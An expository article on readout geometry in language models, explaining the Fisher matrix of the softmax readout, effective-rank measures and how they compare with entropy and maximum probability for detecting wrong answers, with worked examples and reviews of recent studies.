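# Readout geometry as a signal of uncertainty in language models

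## The readout of a language model and the kinds of uncertainty

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, its layers produce a final vector of numbers, and a short last step, the readout, turns that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Readout geometry is the study of the shape of this step, meaning which movements of the vector change the probabilities, by how much, and in how many directions. Researchers hope this shape can show when the model is unsure, and they focus mostly on two quantities. The readout Fisher matrix measures how strongly the output reacts to small movements of the vector, and its effective rank is a soft count of the directions that matter.

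Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A measure that reliably rose before a wrong answer would let a system decline to answer, look something up or ask a person. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of clinical triage. A model with low confidence in most of its errors sets those cases aside for a clinician, while an equally accurate model without that property can place a life-threatening case behind a routine one.

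### From hidden state to probabilities

Before the readout proper, a final normalisation rescales the vector. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides it by the root mean square of its coordinates (and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which the example below sets to 1). The result is the hidden state h. The unembedding matrix W has one row per token, and the dot product of a token's row with h is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any real number. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, so that they become probabilities:

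pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z = Wh.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates and real vocabularies have many thousands of tokens, but two coordinates and three tokens are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the last layer outputs the vector (7, 1) for the prompt "The capital of France is". The vector's root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and dividing by it gives h = (1.4, 0.2).

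| Token | Row of W | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.665 |
| Lyon | (1, 3) | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.245 |
| Rome | (1, −2) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.090 |

The readout discards some information. The vector (14, 2) would have given the same h, because normalisation removes length. Adding 10 to all three logits would have left the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues go through these losses one at a time in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026). They add that the unembedding matrix, which researchers usually assume to have full rank, in general preserves the normalised state. So two different hidden states will normally give different probabilities, though the difference may be far too small to notice.

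Two uncertainty scores can be computed from the probabilities with little extra work. Entropy is the average surprise of the distribution, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, in nats. In the example it is 0.83. For three tokens, it ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Maximum probability is the largest entry, here 0.665. The two scores usually rank two predictions the same way by certainty, but not always. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) is less certain than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) by maximum probability, but more certain by entropy, which is 0.69 for the first and 0.95 for the second.

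A model's probability for a multi-token answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Researchers often average log probabilities or entropies over the tokens instead, so that length alone does not make an answer look uncertain. Eusebi and colleagues describe maximum probability as the default approach for multiple-choice questions and say it is often surprisingly competitive. Any geometric measure has to beat these scores to be worth using, since it requires the same inputs and more computation.

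### Three things called uncertainty

A spread-out distribution does not explain its own spread, and the word "uncertainty" covers at least three different situations.

Many tokens could follow the prompt "For lunch I had a", and a good model should divide its probability among them. Statisticians call this spread aleatoric, meaning that more information about the world would not remove it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training data improves on a forecast of 50%. In language, much of the spread comes only from wording. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) uses the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", to which a model may reply "The capital of France is Paris." or "It's Paris." If the first token is equally likely to be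 "The", "It" or "Paris", and all three openings lead to the answer Paris, the entropy at that token is 1.10 nats, the maximum for three candidates, even though there is no doubt about the fact.

The prompt "The architect Eliel Saarinen's shoe size was" has one right answer, but a model whose training data didn't include it can only spread its probability over plausible sizes. This is missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes the expected symptom as an output distribution that moves towards uniform. But the lunch prompt has the same symptom. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats whether the tokens are the outcomes of a coin flip or two guesses at a fact.

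The difference can still exist inside the network. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) describes a small experiment with synthetic questions. Some questions had a random answer that stayed fixed, so a model could memorise it, while others got a new random answer every time. The experimenters trained a model of about 100 million parameters on both kinds and then put an example answer in its prompt. The model changed its prediction for the questions with fixed answers, even when the example was wrong, but not for the others. Each question carried a marker showing which kind it was, which makes the task much easier than it would be in ordinary text. The distinction also appeared in how the predictions responded to new information, which a single distribution cannot show.

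The last prompt is "The capital of Australia is". Suppose a model puts 0.95 on "Sydney". The distribution has hardly any spread and shows no sign of ignorance, but the correct answer is Canberra. Whether an answer is wrong depends on the world as well as on the model. Liang and colleagues define "uncertainty" as the dispersion of the model's predictive state, which has no ground truth, and "confidence" as the model's belief that its prediction is correct, which needs a ground truth. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) accept that false statements can occur at low uncertainty, for instance when the model's knowledge is systematically incorrect or outdated.

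People who use these systems mostly care about wrong answers, so researchers focus on them too. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 test their scores against correctness. Some experimenters also choose questions that avoid the other kinds of spread. For example, Eusebi and colleagues use only four-option multiple-choice questions, where the model answers with a letter and has no choice of wording.

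### Testing an uncertainty score

Suppose a model answers five questions, with maximum probability as its confidence.

| Question | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right |
| B | 0.90 | wrong |
| C | 0.80 | right |
| D | 0.60 | right |
| E | 0.40 | wrong |

AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The two wrong answers, B and E, and the three right ones make six pairs. The score ranks E as more uncertain than all three right answers, but ranks B as more uncertain than only one of them, A. It therefore orders four of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

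A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. With two bins split at 0.75, the upper bin has a mean confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.67, while in the lower bin both are 0.50. The expected calibration error is 0.13.

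In selective answering, the model abstains on its least certain cases. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the model answers only A, its risk is zero. Adding B raises the risk to one half. The risk then falls to a third and a quarter as the next two questions are added, and rises to 40% with all five. The average risk over the five coverage levels is 0.30. This average is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. A hospital that tolerated 10% errors could let this model answer just one question in five, only because B, its second most certain answer, is wrong.

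These tests can disagree. Halving every confidence in the table would change the calibration error but not the AUROC or the AURC. A constant score of 0.60, equal to the model's accuracy, would have a calibration error of zero but would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), mean token entropy ranked answers slightly better than sequence probability (an AUROC of 0.694 against 0.676) but had a worse calibration error (0.567 against 0.524). Ranking and selective answering are the natural tests for geometric measures. An effective rank of 3.2 is not a probability, so calibration has no meaning for it until someone fits a function that converts it to one.

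A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee safe abstention. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested several entropy-based scores on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One was semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. On biomedical questions, none of these scores could bring Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% unless the model abstained on nearly every question. AUROC averages over all pairs of correct and incorrect answers, whereas meeting a strict error limit depends on the few most confident answers. Yet 81 of the 146 correctness papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues report only ranking measures.

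How much a method can improve on scores that take little compute depends heavily on the task. Eusebi and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the model's internal updates, together with maximum probability, and compared it with maximum probability alone on nine models. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the classifier never gained as much as one AURC point (on a scale of 100), and it did slightly worse on three of the models. On HaluSum, a test built on document summaries, it gained about 10 to 21 points.

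Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness from progressively more information. Adding hidden-state features to features of the token probabilities and of sampled answers changed the AUROC by between −0.003 and +0.036, across three models and three question sets. These changes are modest, at least for this family of classifiers and for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, the comparison already included sampled answers, which required twenty extra generations per question. A geometric measure that needs a single pass could be useful even if it adds little to the features they already had.

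Correlation with entropy is not evidence that a new measure detects errors. Some correlation is expected, since both respond to probability spread over several tokens. A measure that ranks answers exactly as entropy does has the same AUROC, so it performs just as badly where entropy fails. In tests by Wang and colleagues, length-normalised entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 for Llama-2-7B on trivia questions but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on biomedical ones.

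In the three-token example, if the last layer had produced (1, 7) instead of (7, 1), the readout would have put 0.93 on "Lyon" with an entropy of 0.26 nats, and any measure that tracked entropy would have given that wrong answer a safer score than the right one at 0.83. Evidence for a measure has to come from answers already marked right or wrong, where the measure must separate the two better than entropy and maximum probability do, or still separate them when those scores are equal.

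### Four positions on readout geometry

Researchers' results point towards four different views of where a useful signal might be:

- The geometry of the unembedding adds something to the token probabilities, because it matters which way the competing tokens point as well as how likely they are; Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, builds a measure on this idea that has an orientation, which entropy lacks.
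- Effective rank largely restates the token probabilities, a view that gets partial support from Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, who predicts a closely related count of directions from the probabilities and the unembedding rows without computing a single eigenvalue.
- The useful signal lies in low-sensitivity directions, along which the hidden state can move with almost no change in the output, and where *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) locates a pair of features whose activity follows output entropy closely.
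- The better measure is the spread of hidden states across several sampled answers, which Wang and colleagues summarise with an effective rank of their own, computed from the states themselves and not from the readout.

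## The Fisher information of the readout and its effective rank

The argument for readout geometry and the objection that it duplicates the information in the token probabilities both concern the readout Fisher matrix F. This matrix has one row and one column for each coordinate of the hidden state.

### Deriving the matrix

When the hidden state moves from h to h + δ, the logit of token i changes by wᵢ·δ, where wᵢ is the token's row of W. An equal change in every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the effect of the move depends on how much the changes differ between tokens. In the example with Paris, Lyon and Rome, a move of 0.1 along the second coordinate changes the three logits by 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The variance of these changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is 0.0174. F is the matrix for which the variance equals δᵀFδ for every δ.

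The formula follows from the general definition of Fisher information. For each possible outcome, take the gradient of its log probability and multiply that gradient by its own transpose, then average over the outcomes. Machine-learning researchers usually take the gradient with respect to the model's weights. For the readout, the weights stay fixed and the gradient is with respect to the hidden state, as it is in the work of Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, on the internal representations of language and vision models. The log probability of token i is

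ln pᵢ = wᵢ·h − A(h), where A(h) = ln Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h).

The gradient of A is the probability-weighted average of the rows, w̄ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ, so the gradient of ln pᵢ is wᵢ − w̄. Averaging the products gives

F = Σᵢ pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)(wᵢ − w̄)ᵀ = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

The first form is the covariance of the unembedding rows when tokens are drawn with probabilities p. In the second form, the middle matrix, C = diag(p) − ppᵀ, depends only on the probabilities, and the outer factors depend only on the unembedding rows. C is the Fisher matrix with respect to the logits. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) derives its entries, which are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. In the example, w̄ is (1.67, 1.22), and F has 0.22 and 1.74 on its diagonal and −0.15 off it.

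The usual measure of the change from one distribution p to another, p′, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(pᵢ/p′ᵢ) under p. It is zero when the two are the same. For softmax it has an exact form:

KL = A(h + δ) − A(h) − w̄·δ.

Expanding A(h + δ) around h gives a linear term, w̄·δ, which cancels, and a quadratic term, ½δᵀFδ, since F is the second derivative of A. The remaining terms are third order or higher in δ.

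| Move in the example | Predicted KL, ½δᵀFδ | Actual KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 along the first coordinate | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 along the second coordinate | 0.0087 | 0.0084 |
| 1 along the second coordinate | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Of two moves of the same length, one has almost eight times the effect of the other. The prediction is good for short moves but about a quarter too high for the long one.

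The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the sensitivity of the output along its direction. The example has eigenvalues 1.75 and 0.21. Their sum, the trace, is 1.96, the total variance of the rows. *Fisher Width* (Vu, 2026) describes the same covariance form for exponential families, a broad class of distributions, and uses the trace as the total Fisher information.

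F is also the second derivative of the training loss with respect to the hidden state. If token c is correct, the loss is A(h) − w_c·h. The term that depends on c is linear in h, so its second derivative is zero and F is the same whichever token is correct. F therefore describes the model's prediction and contains no separate information about whether that prediction is right.

### Why this is the natural geometry of softmax

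Euclidean distance treats every direction of the hidden state alike. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two hidden states should count as close when they lead to similar outputs, which for a softmax model means a small KL divergence. The exact form above is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. It provides a second way to describe the state, by the average row w̄ instead of h, and F converts a small change in h into a change in w̄ through Δw̄ ≈ FΔh.

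Park and colleagues tested the idea on steering, which means changing a hidden state so that the output expresses a concept. The standard method adds the concept's direction β, found with a linear classifier, to h. Their alternative, dual steering, adds β to w̄, which requires solving FΔh = εβ for a series of small steps ε. They prove that, among all states with a chosen classifier score, dual steering reaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting state, if such a state exists.

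One test used steering to change "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates" in the language model Gemma-3-4B. Standard steering put considerable probability on the unrelated token "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly from the base forms to the new ones. Across the concepts tested, dual steering disturbed the rest of the distribution less, although standard steering sometimes did nearly as well. These results are good evidence that F measures changes in output better than ordinary distance does, but they don't directly show whether a number computed from F tracks uncertainty.

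The same work shows that F is close to singular when the model is nearly certain. If a prompt leaves appreciable probability only on "father" and "uncle", for example, the covariance has almost no component along the direction from "father" to "mother", and the steering equation has no usable solution. Park and colleagues get around this by adding a small constant, α = 0.005, to every eigenvalue.

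### Counting the directions

F normally has full rank whether the model is certain or guessing, so its rank, the number of eigenvalues above zero, is not a useful count of the directions that matter. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so for every prompt C has a rank of one less than the vocabulary size. The only direction it lacks is the equal change in all logits. Park and colleagues give figures of about 262,000 tokens for the vocabulary and about 2,000 coordinates for the hidden state. With so many more tokens than coordinates, the differences between rows normally span the whole space, which gives F full rank. In the example, F has rank 2 both when the readout puts 0.665 on "Paris" and when the other vector, (1, 7), leads it to put 0.93 on "Lyon". On a real computer, rounding would turn some tiny eigenvalues into zeros, but the count would then depend on the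 precision of the arithmetic.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, met a similar difficulty in signal processing, where some algorithms adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. This is hard to do with an integer, so they proposed a version that takes real values. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, take the entropy of the resulting shares and exponentiate it:

effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ), where sᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

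The singular values of F are its eigenvalues because F is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. In the example, the shares are 0.89 and 0.11, their entropy is 0.34, and the effective rank is 1.40, compared with 1.07 for the "Lyon" state. In a tutorial on such measures, Del Giudice (2020) interprets this kind of count as the equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

The effective rank depends on whether the formula is applied to the eigenvalues of F or to their square roots. These square roots are the singular values of B, where F = BᵀB and row i of B is √pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄). In the example, using the singular values of B gives 1.77 instead of 1.40. Two papers could therefore report different effective ranks for the same readout without either being wrong. From here on, we compute the effective rank of F from its eigenvalues.

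Three other counts are common, and each has its own value in the example:

- The participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², is 1.23.
- The stable rank, Σλ / λ_max, is 1.12. For a general matrix the definition uses squared singular values, so this is the stable rank of B.
- The damped count, Σ λ/(λ + α), is 1.97 with α = 0.005. A direction adds nearly 1 to it if its eigenvalue is far above α, and nearly 0 if it is far below.

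The participation ratio can be computed without finding any eigenvalues, because Σλ is the sum of F's diagonal entries and Σλ² is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The stable rank requires only the largest eigenvalue. A post on the mathematics blog kexue.fm notes that, for general matrices too, finding the largest singular value takes less computation than finding all of them, as the effective rank requires.

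Effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank do not depend on the overall scale of F. Dividing F by 100 leaves all three unchanged but reduces the damped count in the example from 1.97 to 1.07. Stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than effective rank. Of the three, effective rank gives the most weight to small eigenvalues.

### Four worked cases

In the cases below, the unembedding rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, except where two rows coincide. When no rows coincide, F has the same nonzero eigenvalues as C, and its trace is 1 − Σpᵢ². Tokens not mentioned have negligible probability.

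| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Trace | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Damped count (α = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Two tokens at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.9, and ten tokens at 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Three tokens at 1/3 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.97 |
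| Three tokens at 1/3, two with the same row | 1.10 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

**Equally likely tokens.** With k tokens at probability 1/k, F has k − 1 eigenvalues of 1/k, one for each independent contrast between the tokens, so the effective rank is k − 1. The entropy is ln k, so effective rank adds no information beyond entropy in this case. At k = 1 all the eigenvalues are zero and the formula gives 0/0, so effective rank is undefined when the model is completely certain, which is when an uncertainty score should be lowest.

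When only two tokens have nonzero probability, q and 1 − q, F has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2q(1 − q), along the line between the two tokens' rows. This eigenvalue makes up the whole trace for any q, so the effective rank is 1 for both a coin flip and a 99% prediction, while the trace falls from 0.5 to about 0.02 and the entropy from 0.69 to 0.06. Because effective rank ignores scale, it cannot distinguish a guess between two candidates from near-certainty, and anyone who uses it as an uncertainty score would at least need to report the trace as well. The damped count does fall, but only to 0.80, and how far it falls depends on α. With α = 0.1, it would fall from 0.83 to 0.17.

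In this example, one token has probability 0.9 and ten others have probability 0.01 each. F has one eigenvalue of 0.099, for the contrast between the likely token and the other ten, and nine eigenvalues of 0.01, for the contrasts among those ten. The small eigenvalues make up nearly half the trace and raise the effective rank to 5.7, compared with 1 for a coin flip. The coin flip is the less certain prediction by both entropy (0.69 against 0.56 nats) and maximum probability (0.5 against 0.9). Effective rank reverses this order, so it measures something different from entropy. But the reversal here comes from unlikely tokens, which makes it hard to defend as a better reading of the model's uncertainty.

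Longer tails make the effect much larger. If the same 10% is spread over a thousand tokens at 0.0001 each, the entropy is 1.02 nats, the participation ratio 4.4 and the effective rank about 75. This matters for computation because researchers often leave out the tail. Park and colleagues keep the 20,000 most likely tokens and find almost no error in the matrix. *FishBack* (2026), which applies Fisher geometry to steering at earlier layers, keeps roughly a thousand tokens and 50 directions, so its matrix cannot have an effective rank above 50.

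Park and colleagues measure their error with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the thousand-token example, the tail's eigenvalues have a Frobenius norm of only 0.003, although they make up more than half the trace. A truncation accurate enough for steering may therefore still change the effective rank a lot. Tanvir and Zhong, who also truncate, recommend checking how the results vary with the number of tokens kept.

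Three equally likely tokens normally give an effective rank of 2. If two of them have identical rows in the readout matrix, no change in the hidden state can make one more likely relative to the other. It can only shift probability between that pair and the third token, so the effective rank is 1. The entropy is 1.10 nats either way, since it depends only on the probabilities. This is the only one of the four cases in which the effective rank is affected by something other than the probabilities.

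Real vocabularies seldom have identical rows, but similar rows have the same effect to a lesser degree. If the two rows have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the effective rank is 1.29. This would be an advantage if tokens with similar rows also have similar meanings, because a model that splits its probability between two spellings of one answer would look less uncertain than one that splits it between two different answers.

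### Three matrices, three ranks

Papers on language models use "rank" and "effective rank" for at least three matrices, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

The rank of a model's unembedding matrix W is fixed after training, and it limits the set of distributions the model can produce across all prompts. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) proves that when the hidden state has d coordinates, at most d + 1 of the log-probability vectors that softmax can output are linearly independent. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) shows that if the table of true log probabilities, with one row per context, has a rank above d + 1, the model must be wrong about some context, however well it is trained.

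We can compute the effective rank of a readout matrix in the same way. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023) does this for models of neural activity with between 2 and 10 internal dimensions, and finds that the effective rank of the readout levels off at about 4. This value describes the readout as a whole, so it could not show that a model is unsure about one question and sure about the next.

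The matrix F depends on the token probabilities, which change at every position, so an answer of twenty tokens has twenty matrices, each with its own effective rank. A single score for the answer requires averaging these ranks or choosing one position. Averaging the matrices first can give a different result. If the model assigns probability 1/2 to each of two tokens at one position, and to each of two other tokens at the next, each F has an effective rank of 1, but their average has an effective rank of 2. Tanvir and Zhong average the matrices over groups of reworded inputs because they want directions that matter to the whole group.

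Wang and colleagues use the effective rank of a stack of hidden states, with one state per row, which gives one value for each response or set of samples. This rank measures how much the states differ from one another, while F measures how the output changes around a single state. If five samples all produced the same hidden state, the stack would have an effective rank of 1, even if ten equally likely tokens gave F an effective rank of 9 there. Five perpendicular states of equal length would give the stack an effective rank of 5, even if two equally likely tokens gave F an effective rank of 1 at each state.

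### Before the final normalisation and at earlier layers

F describes changes to the final hidden state h, after the last normalisation. For changes to an earlier vector x, the chain rule gives the Fisher matrix JᵀFJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to x. The eigenvalues of JᵀFJ can differ from those of F even though the output probabilities are the same, so any count of directions has to be reported with the point in the network where it applies.

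If we take the matrix just before the normalisation, small changes along x have no effect on the output, because RMSNorm removes the length of x. RMSNorm divides small changes in the remaining directions by the root mean square of x, which divides the sensitivity by the square of that number. In the example, x is (7, 1), with a root mean square of 5. Only one nonzero eigenvalue remains, 0.070, so the effective rank falls from 1.40 to 1. In a model with thousands of coordinates, losing one direction would hardly change the effective rank.

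The vector (14, 2) leads to the same h and the same probabilities as (7, 1), but its eigenvalue before normalisation is 0.0175, a quarter of the value for (7, 1). This difference in scale changes the trace and the damped count but not effective rank. The learned weights in RMSNorm can also change effective rank, because they stretch some coordinates more than others.

At an earlier layer, J covers all the remaining layers. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) study this matrix, which they call K, in ten open models ranging in size from Llama-3.2-1B to Gemma-2-9B. Their x includes the vectors at every token position up to the one being predicted, because later layers can combine them. They never write K out in full. To multiply it by a vector, they compute the vector's effect on the logits, multiply by C and carry the result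 back to the layer. Their estimates for one dataset, with 32 examples of 512 tokens, took from 0.8 GPU-hours for the smallest model to 6 for the largest. Computing the readout matrix F requires only W and the probabilities, with no such passes through the network.

Their first experiment tests the quadratic prediction. They added random perturbations of several sizes to the state at a layer, ran the rest of the model and compared the actual change in KL divergence with ½δᵀKδ. The prediction became highly accurate at moderate sizes, where the change was large enough to stand out from numerical noise. In a second version, they perturbed the state along the most sensitive directions. The correlation between predicted and actual change was then highest for the smallest perturbations and generally declined as they grew, as expected of a local approximation. The two results are compatible because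 a small move in a sensitive direction can still produce a measurable change. However, the accuracy curves for random perturbations average R² values after clipping them to between −1 and 1, which hides how badly the worst cases failed.

In the same experiment, Mudarisov and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence with the ordinary training loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token more probability. Here ½δᵀKδ alone predicted the change much less accurately, and the gradient of the loss accounted for nearly all of it. Unlike K, that gradient depends on which token is correct.

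They then compared perturbations of equal length along K's leading directions and along directions perpendicular to them. Perturbations along the leading directions changed the output by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer, and the gap was usually wider towards the end of the network. *FishBack* likewise reports that the output is much more sensitive to some directions than to others at every layer it examines.

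Mudarisov and colleagues count the sensitive directions with the participation ratio of K, which they call the "effective observable rank". It rises gradually with depth, most clearly in the middle and later layers, and stays far below the number of coordinates in the hidden state. This supports the idea that only a small part of the space affects the next prediction. But the participation ratio can differ from the effective rank, as in the third worked case, where they were 3.3 and 5.7 respectively, so their values cannot be used as effective ranks. They also did not compare the count with entropy or with the correctness of answers, and a low average over ordinary text does not show whether the count tracks uncertainty.

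Their practical tests concern compression. In one, they trained small compressed models to imitate the originals and added a penalty for errors in sensitive directions. They computed the penalty with a simpler matrix, obtained by passing an intermediate state straight through the final normalisation and the unembedding, skipping the remaining layers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The penalty lowered perplexity in 9 of 14 matched comparisons with one training objective and in 10 of 14 with another. With a third, it lowered perplexity in 8 of 14 but raised average perplexity by 38 points. The compressed models were all poor, with perplexities between about 320 and 2,400, so this is modest evidence that the sensitive directions are useful for training.

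## The case that unembedding geometry adds to token probabilities

Entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which token has which. If "Lyon" and "Rome" swapped their probabilities of 0.245 and 0.090 in the example with Paris, Lyon and Rome, the entropy would stay at 0.83 nats and the maximum probability at 0.665. But the row for "Rome" is further from the row for "Paris" than the row for "Lyon" is, so the trace of F would rise from 1.96 to 2.48 and its effective rank would fall from 1.40 to 1.27. The distance to the nearest point where another token overtakes "Paris" would fall from 0.45 to 0.32.

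So the geometry contains information that entropy lacks. Using it to measure uncertainty relies on the earlier premise about tokens with similar rows, that distances between rows reflect how much it matters which token is chosen. If that holds, a geometric score could identify a harmless split of probability between near-synonyms in a single forward pass, whereas semantic entropy needs several sampled answers.

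The premise is plausible but far from certain. Training tends to give similar rows to tokens that occur in similar contexts, and "Monday" and "Tuesday" occur in similar contexts even though a single meeting can't be on both days. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether row distances help in practice.

### Direct tests of effective rank

No published study appears to have tested whether the effective rank of F predicts the correctness of answers. The closest work, by Wang and colleagues, uses the effective rank of a stack of hidden states instead. They reason that the exponential of an entropy gives an equivalent number of equally likely categories, so the effective rank of the stack should approximate the number of distinct meanings in it. This reasoning doesn't carry over to F, because its eigenvalues describe contrasts between candidate tokens, not between meanings.

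In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) derives the same matrix F and uses it to measure distance between hidden states. He tests his theory on six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The predictions are about the shape of the hidden-state space, such as how many of its dimensions the states occupy (1–3%), not whether the models answer correctly.

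Liang and colleagues provide some indirect support for looking at the directions that the readout uses most. They trained one classifier to predict correctness from the full hidden state and another from only the part along the strongest directions of W, and the full-state classifier was barely better. This doesn't show that effective rank is useful, because effective rank reduces those directions to a count, while a trained classifier can use any pattern in them.

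The missing test would take little computation. A program could keep the thousand most likely tokens at each position and find the eigenvalues of BBᵀ, a thousand-by-thousand matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as F. It could then compare the AUROC of effective rank with those of entropy and maximum probability on the same answers. Until someone does this, the evidence for readout geometry has to come from the direction of the uncertainty, the sensitivity of the output, and the distance to a rival token.

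### The direction of the uncertainty

When a model splits its probability between two tokens, it still has to output one of them, and the next step receives only that token's embedding. Modenbach argues that this choice destroys some of the information in the hidden state, and he calls these positions "blurred".

The construction uses the hidden state h and the embedding vectors v₁ and v₂ of the two most likely tokens, with each token vector scaled by its probability. These three vectors span a slanted box whose volume is large only if the probability is split fairly evenly and the vectors point in different directions. Suppose all three vectors have length 1 before scaling, each token has probability 0.5, and both token vectors are perpendicular to h. The volume is 0.25 if the token vectors are also perpendicular to each other, and 0.04 if the angle between them is 10 degrees. The entropy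 is 0.69 nats in both cases.

A volume has no direction, so Modenbach uses the same three vectors to define a rotation. Each small movement of h produces a slight rotation in the planes that h forms with v₁ and v₂. Its strength is proportional to 4p₁p₂, which is 1 for an even split, 0.36 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.04 for 0.99 and 0.01. He then follows a small closed loop around h and combines the rotations along the way. They would cancel in a flat geometry, but here they leave a remainder, the curvature, which he applies to the model's internal state at a middle layer. The result is a vector q, which he suggests treating as an "uncertainty vector", much as entropy is an uncertainty scalar.

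The vectors v₁ and v₂ in Modenbach's measure are rows of the input embedding matrix, not the unembedding matrix W. W affects the measure only through the choice of the two tokens and their probabilities. Many models use one matrix for both, but in a model with separate matrices, the measure describes a different geometry from that of F, which limits what it can show about the readout.

He tested the construction on chess. He gave the models the moves of a game and told them to think step by step and find the best next move. He then looked for places in the written reasoning where swapping the two most likely tokens changed the final recommendation. In one case, writing "step" instead of "position" after "Let's analyze the" changed the recommended move from b5 to Nc5. He tried every possible swap and found 4,000 such branch points. They typically changed a chess engine's evaluation by about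 0.9 pawns (a knight is worth about 3).

To see whether q had any meaning, he trained 737 linear classifiers on the middle-layer states. Each classifier predicts whether a particular piece is on a particular square and has a direction in the space of internal states. The absolute cosine similarity between that direction and q measures how strongly the uncertainty involves that piece and square. He developed the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and kept Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct for a final check.

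On Qwen, the q vectors formed two visible groups along their main axes of variation. In one group, the best-matching classifiers mostly concerned the d-file, and in the other, the f-file or a-file. Modenbach also took the difference between the q vectors for the two continuations at each branch point. This difference matched the classifiers for valuable pieces more strongly than those for pawns, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between similarity and piece value (p = 0.037).

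The controls support the claim that the two groups come from this particular construction, because none of them produced the groups. The two main axes captured about 53% of the variance in q with the real operator, about 35% with a random rotation of the same overall size, and 31% with simpler rotations that turned h onto one of the two token vectors.

The evidence about piece values is much weaker. The correlation covers only five piece types, since the king has no standard value, and an exact permutation test for five items gives a two-sided p-value of 0.083 rather than 0.037. On Mistral, the held-out model, the correlation was −0.90, so the similarity was lowest for the most valuable pieces. Modenbach describes this as a similar relationship and suggests that the poorer Mistral classifiers made the data noisier, but noise would normally weaken a correlation rather than reverse it.

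Modenbach also compared classifiers for pieces that were on the board with classifiers for pieces that were not. The distributions of their similarities to q were indistinguishable. The two sets differed only when Modenbach took the best match from each. This difference could partly reflect the size of the sets, because at most 32 classifiers can describe pieces on the board, and the largest of about 700 values tends to exceed the largest of 32.

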